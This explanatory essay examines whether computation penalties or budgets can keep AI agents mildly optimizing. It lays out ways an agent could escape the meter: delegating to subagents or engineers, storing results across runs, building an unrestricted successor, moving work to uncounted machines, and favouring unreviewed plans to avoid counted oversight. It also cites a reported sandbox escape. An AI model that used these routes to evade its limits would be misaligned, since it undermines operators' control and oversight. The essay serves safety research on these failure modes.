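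Kinniment suggests building systems in which execution takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan. If every plan took 40 units of computation to execute, the penalty for execution would not affect the agent's ranking of plans, but it could still make the task not worth doing. She expects a penalty to favor simple plans even then, because they take less computation to think about. This might not be bad in itself, she says, but a simple plan is not necessarily modest, as the program that makes paperclips forever shows.

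Counting execution also has the advantage that a computation penalty can give the agent a reason to stop. Kinniment illustrates this with an agent that solves a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. Once it is confident of most of them, the penalty for further computation outweighs the benefit, so the agent does best to use as little as possible from then on, perhaps by switching itself off. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it gives up at once. An agent with a budget instead of a penalty has no such reason to stop, so it may as well use what is left to check its answers again.

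Exempting execution leaves a large amount of computation uncounted. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI system that is looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease and proposes to rent computing resources for a broad search through possible remedies. They present this as a plan that people might approve. Thinking of the plan takes very little deliberation, but carrying it out is itself a search, which a limit on deliberation would not restrict.

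### Tools, people and stored results

Software developers already use delegation to save an agent's tokens. *Changes to Subagents* (Willison, 2026) describes coding agents that hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works separately while the first one waits. The subagent starts with a fresh context (the text a model works from), so it doesn't use up tokens from the first agent's limit. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that in long jobs this saving matters more than speed, because every token in the main agent's context takes up some of its attention.

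Willison and Garg describe good engineering rather than evasion, and somebody still pays for the subagent's tokens. But a designer who counted only the tokens in the main agent's context would miss all of the subagent's work. The designer could miss work done by people too. If an agent asked a thousand engineers for a design each and then picked the best, the count would include only the computation it used to pick.

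Stored results are harder to notice because the agent may have produced them within its budget. Suppose an agent with a cap of 10 draws per run faces the same task every day and keeps a note of the best plan it has found. On the first day, it has a 9.6% chance of choosing a plan from the top 1%. By the tenth day it has seen 100 plans and the chance is 63%, and by the fiftieth it is over 99%. The agent has kept to its cap every day, but the cap doesn't limit the total number of plans it compares across days.

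Training raises the same problem on a much larger scale. A trained model's parameters store the results of a long search, and a per-run meter counts none of the computation used in that search. A designer can erase an agent's notes between runs, but erasing what the agent learned in training would also erase its abilities.

### Building a second agent

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong considers an AI whose goal is to achieve X using only a certain number of computer cycles. The AI could create a second agent that pursues X without the restriction. It would stay within its own limit as long as creating the second agent didn't take too many cycles. Armstrong notes that switching off the original AI would then achieve little, because the second agent would keep pursuing X.

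Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about effort in Arbital's article on mild optimization. A sufficiently intelligent person who felt lazy might build an AI to do the work, because that would be easier and take limited effort. A low-effort AI might build a high-effort one for the same reason. He does not want this to count as mild optimization, however little effort it takes the first AI, but building a second AI that is just as mild could be acceptable.

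The search problem shows how much computation an agent would use to build a successor. Suppose the successor would search without limit and find a plan worth almost 1. With a penalty of 0.005 per unit of computation, the agent expects a net payoff of 0.90 from searching by itself, so it gains by building the successor if this takes fewer than 20 units. If plans are worth 100 times as much, it gains if building takes fewer than 200 units. An agent with a cap of 10 units can build a successor only if this takes 10 units or fewer, however much the plans are worth.

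A stricter penalty discourages construction that takes a lot of computation. At 0.125 per unit, the first agent would use at most 4 units on construction. But copying an existing program or sending a request to another machine may take very little computation, in which case neither a cap nor a penalty does much to prevent it.

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. An agent penalized for its own computation but not its successor's is not reflectively stable in how mildly it optimizes. It has no reason to give the successor a computation penalty, because a successor that searched less would find worse plans without reducing the first agent's penalty. According to Arbital's *Other-izing*, finding a decision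 rule that is both reflectively stable and practical for agents with limited computing power is an open problem.

Taylor and colleagues' idea of tuning a system's capabilities until it achieves only good-enough results depends on the system not trying to modify itself or outsource computation to the physical world. They hope such systems could come from research on removing the incentives most goals give an agent to gather resources and protect itself. Part of this research is about designing agents that let people change their objective without trying to cause or prevent the change. A solution might be extended to agents with no incentive to change how much computing power they have, but Taylor and colleagues say the approaches existing in 2016 were far from satisfactory.

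### What the agent gains by moving work off the meter

An agent penalized λ per unit of computation gains λ for every unit it shifts to where it goes uncounted. An agent with a fixed budget gains from this only when the budget limits what it can do. Each unit it shifts then frees another for searching, which adds as much utility as one more unit of budget would (the budget's multiplier).

When the penalty and the budget match, these two gains are equal. They separate when the task changes:

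| Task | Gain per unit moved, with a penalty of 0.005 per unit | Gain per unit moved, with an average budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plans worth up to 1, budget of 10 units | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Plans worth up to 100, budget of 10 units | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Only 50 plans exist, budget of 60 units | 0.005 | 0 |

A budgeted agent has the strongest reason to look for uncounted computation when the stakes are high and the budget is tight. The designer can remove this reason by making the budget so generous that it never limits the agent, but then it no longer serves as a restraint. A penalized agent has some reason to move work to uncounted computation on any task worth some computation, even a trivial one.

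The two agents also use the extra computation differently. Suppose each can move an average of 10 draws per run to an uncounted machine. The penalized agent lowers its penalty by 0.05 but doesn't search any longer, because going from an average of 10 draws to 11 would add 0.005 to the penalty and improve the expected result by only about 0.0045. The budgeted agent gains half as much, 0.025, but becomes less mild because it makes an average of 20 draws instead of 10. If the machine had no limit, both would search for as long as they could.

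These figures assume that moving the work takes no metered computation. Preparing instructions and reading the results would take some, and an agent under either form would not move a piece of work if doing so took more metered computation than it saved.

### Why the meter cannot count everything the agent causes

A designer might respond by counting all the computation that the agent causes. Under a similar proposal on Arbital, the optimizing power of any optimizer that the agent creates, even as a side effect, would count against the agent. Kinniment argues that the agent should be responsible for thinking done by its delegates and successors, but not for all future human thinking. A penalty that makes this distinction seems to Kinniment very hard to specify.

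Almost everything useful that an agent does will cause some human thinking. For example, if a new medicine helps patients live longer, they think for more years. If this thinking counts as computation, a penalized agent may prefer a less effective medicine, and an agent with a budget might not be able to release the medicine at all. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem with impact measures, in which a system builds a house for someone and then lowers its impact score by preventing that person from moving in.

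Such a meter would also discourage human oversight. If a person reviewed the agent's plan, their thinking would count against the agent, because the agent caused it by proposing the plan. The agent would therefore score better with a plan that nobody reviewed. But if the designer exempts all human thinking, the agent can avoid the penalty by giving its search to the thousand engineers.

In their work on side effects, Taylor and colleagues suggest treating effects that follow from achieving the goal as probably intended, and others as probably unintended. As a compromise, a designer could use a similar rule to exempt computation that follows from the agent's success, such as the patients' later thinking, and count computation that contributes to it, such as the engineers' designs. The reviewer's thinking would need its own exemption, because it comes before the goal is achieved. The distinction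 is also unclear in some cases. For example, an agent that paints a car might leave behind a program to guard the paint, which runs after the agent succeeds but also helps preserve that success.

Another option is to count only computation by agents that the first agent creates. This requires a definition of an agent, and Armstrong warns in *Tackling the subagent problem* that the first agent could get around an imperfect definition by building something that falls just outside it. There are many borderline cases, such as Arbital's example of a thermostat, which keeps part of the world at a particular temperature but is hardly an agent.

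Counting only what the agent controls causes a different problem. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows it for impact penalties. A robot in a grid world earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and it incurs a penalty if it becomes able to reach a red button sooner than it could at the start. The shortest route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a longer route to avoid the penalty. But it can build a second robot and send that one by the short route, because the penalty depends only on what the first robot could do.

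This works only if the first robot cannot control the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, it could have the button pressed sooner and would be penalized. A computation meter that counted only machines under the agent's control would similarly give the agent a reason to set up machines it could not control, which would be worse for the designer than ordinary delegation.

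### Whether mildness protects its own penalty

If no meter is perfect, a computation penalty will have gaps that an agent can exploit. Kinniment argues that the penalty may still prevent this to some extent, because finding a way around it takes search and the penalty makes the agent search less. An agent that accepts the first good-enough plan may never find one that avoids the penalty.

The search problem supports her argument. Suppose the agent searches afresh at every step of a long task, and that one plan in 10,000 would let it move all its later computation to a machine whose computation is not counted. Suppose these escape plans also score higher than all others. With a penalty of 0.005 per draw, the agent accepts the first plan it draws from the top tenth, so at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking an escape plan. An agent that searched without limit would certainly find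 one. A cap of 10 draws per step gives almost the same protection as the penalty.

However, the agent has to escape only once. After that it no longer pays for its computation, so its mildness disappears from the next step onward. Kinniment notes that if the chance of escape is the same at every step, the probability that the agent eventually escapes approaches 1. With a chance of 0.1% per step, the probability that it escapes within 1,000 steps is

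1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

She concludes that the designer would need a very low risk per step, a limited number of steps, or some additional safeguard. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps to 1% would require a risk of about one in 100,000 at each step. No penalty can make the risk that low in this example, because even an agent that accepts the first plan it draws will pick an escape plan once in 10,000 steps on average, which gives a total risk of about 9.5%.

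The risk may also grow over time. Suppose the agent finds a way to keep three quarters of the computation in each draw from being counted. The penalty per draw falls to a quarter, so the agent makes twice as many draws, and its risk of complete escape doubles to 0.2% per step. Kinniment warns that such cycles could lead to sudden changes in behavior that are hard to anticipate. A change in the agent's expected rewards could start such a cycle. If plans become 100 times as valuable, the agent accepts only the top 1% of plans, and the risk rises to 1% per step.

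Kinniment's argument is weakest when the agent doesn't have to search for a way to escape the penalty. Agents that can call subagents already know they can delegate, so delegation may be among the first plans they consider. An agent that compares delegating with searching by itself will choose whichever has the higher net value, regardless of its mildness. The penalty therefore prevents only escapes that are hard to find. Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version of her idea to make real agents stably mild, though she is weakly to moderately positive about further research on it.

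### Enforcing the cap or writing it into the goal

An operator can enforce a cap on computation from outside, by having the computer stop the agent's program after, say, 10,000 tokens. The agent's goal need not mention tokens. The operator also does not have to decide which computation in the world the agent is responsible for, because the cap applies only to what runs on the operator's own machines. But the cap gives the agent no reason to avoid using other machines, and if the cap limits how well the agent can achieve its goal, the agent gains by finding some.

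The designer can instead write the cap into the goal. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it paints a car pink and all the computation it is responsible for stays within 10,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is the probability that it has met both conditions. This gives the agent a reason to keep making more certain that it has complied, just as Taylor and colleagues' system keeps confirming that it has made 1,000 paperclips.

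Recounting the agent's past tokens will not change the total. But if the agent is responsible for its delegates, it can always make it slightly less likely that one of them is still running somewhere, or that somebody will restart one. In an extreme case, it might try to take control of every computer on which this could happen. These efforts take computation too, so the meter would limit them unless the agent could do its checking with computation that the meter doesn't count.

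A penalty written into the goal creates less of this pressure, because one extra token lowers the agent's score by only λ instead of by the whole value of the task. The agent still has a reason to minimize metered computation. Arbital similarly argues that impact measures are more likely to break if the agent tries to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place.

An enforced cap avoids this pressure but depends on keeping the agent away from other computers. Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* (September 2026) that an OpenAI agent in training had queried an outside chatbot, though nothing in the article suggests that a compute limit was the reason.

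Arbital recommends trying to make each part of a system safe by itself, then designing the rest as if that part might be flawed. A designer following this advice could enforce a compute cap on the operator's machines and also restrict what the agent can set in motion elsewhere. Arbital describes a very strict restriction: all of the agent's thinking runs locally on fixed, known algorithms, and the agent sets up no outside computation more complicated than a pocket calculator. Such an agent could not work as a coding agent, because nearly any useful program is more complicated than a pocket calculator.
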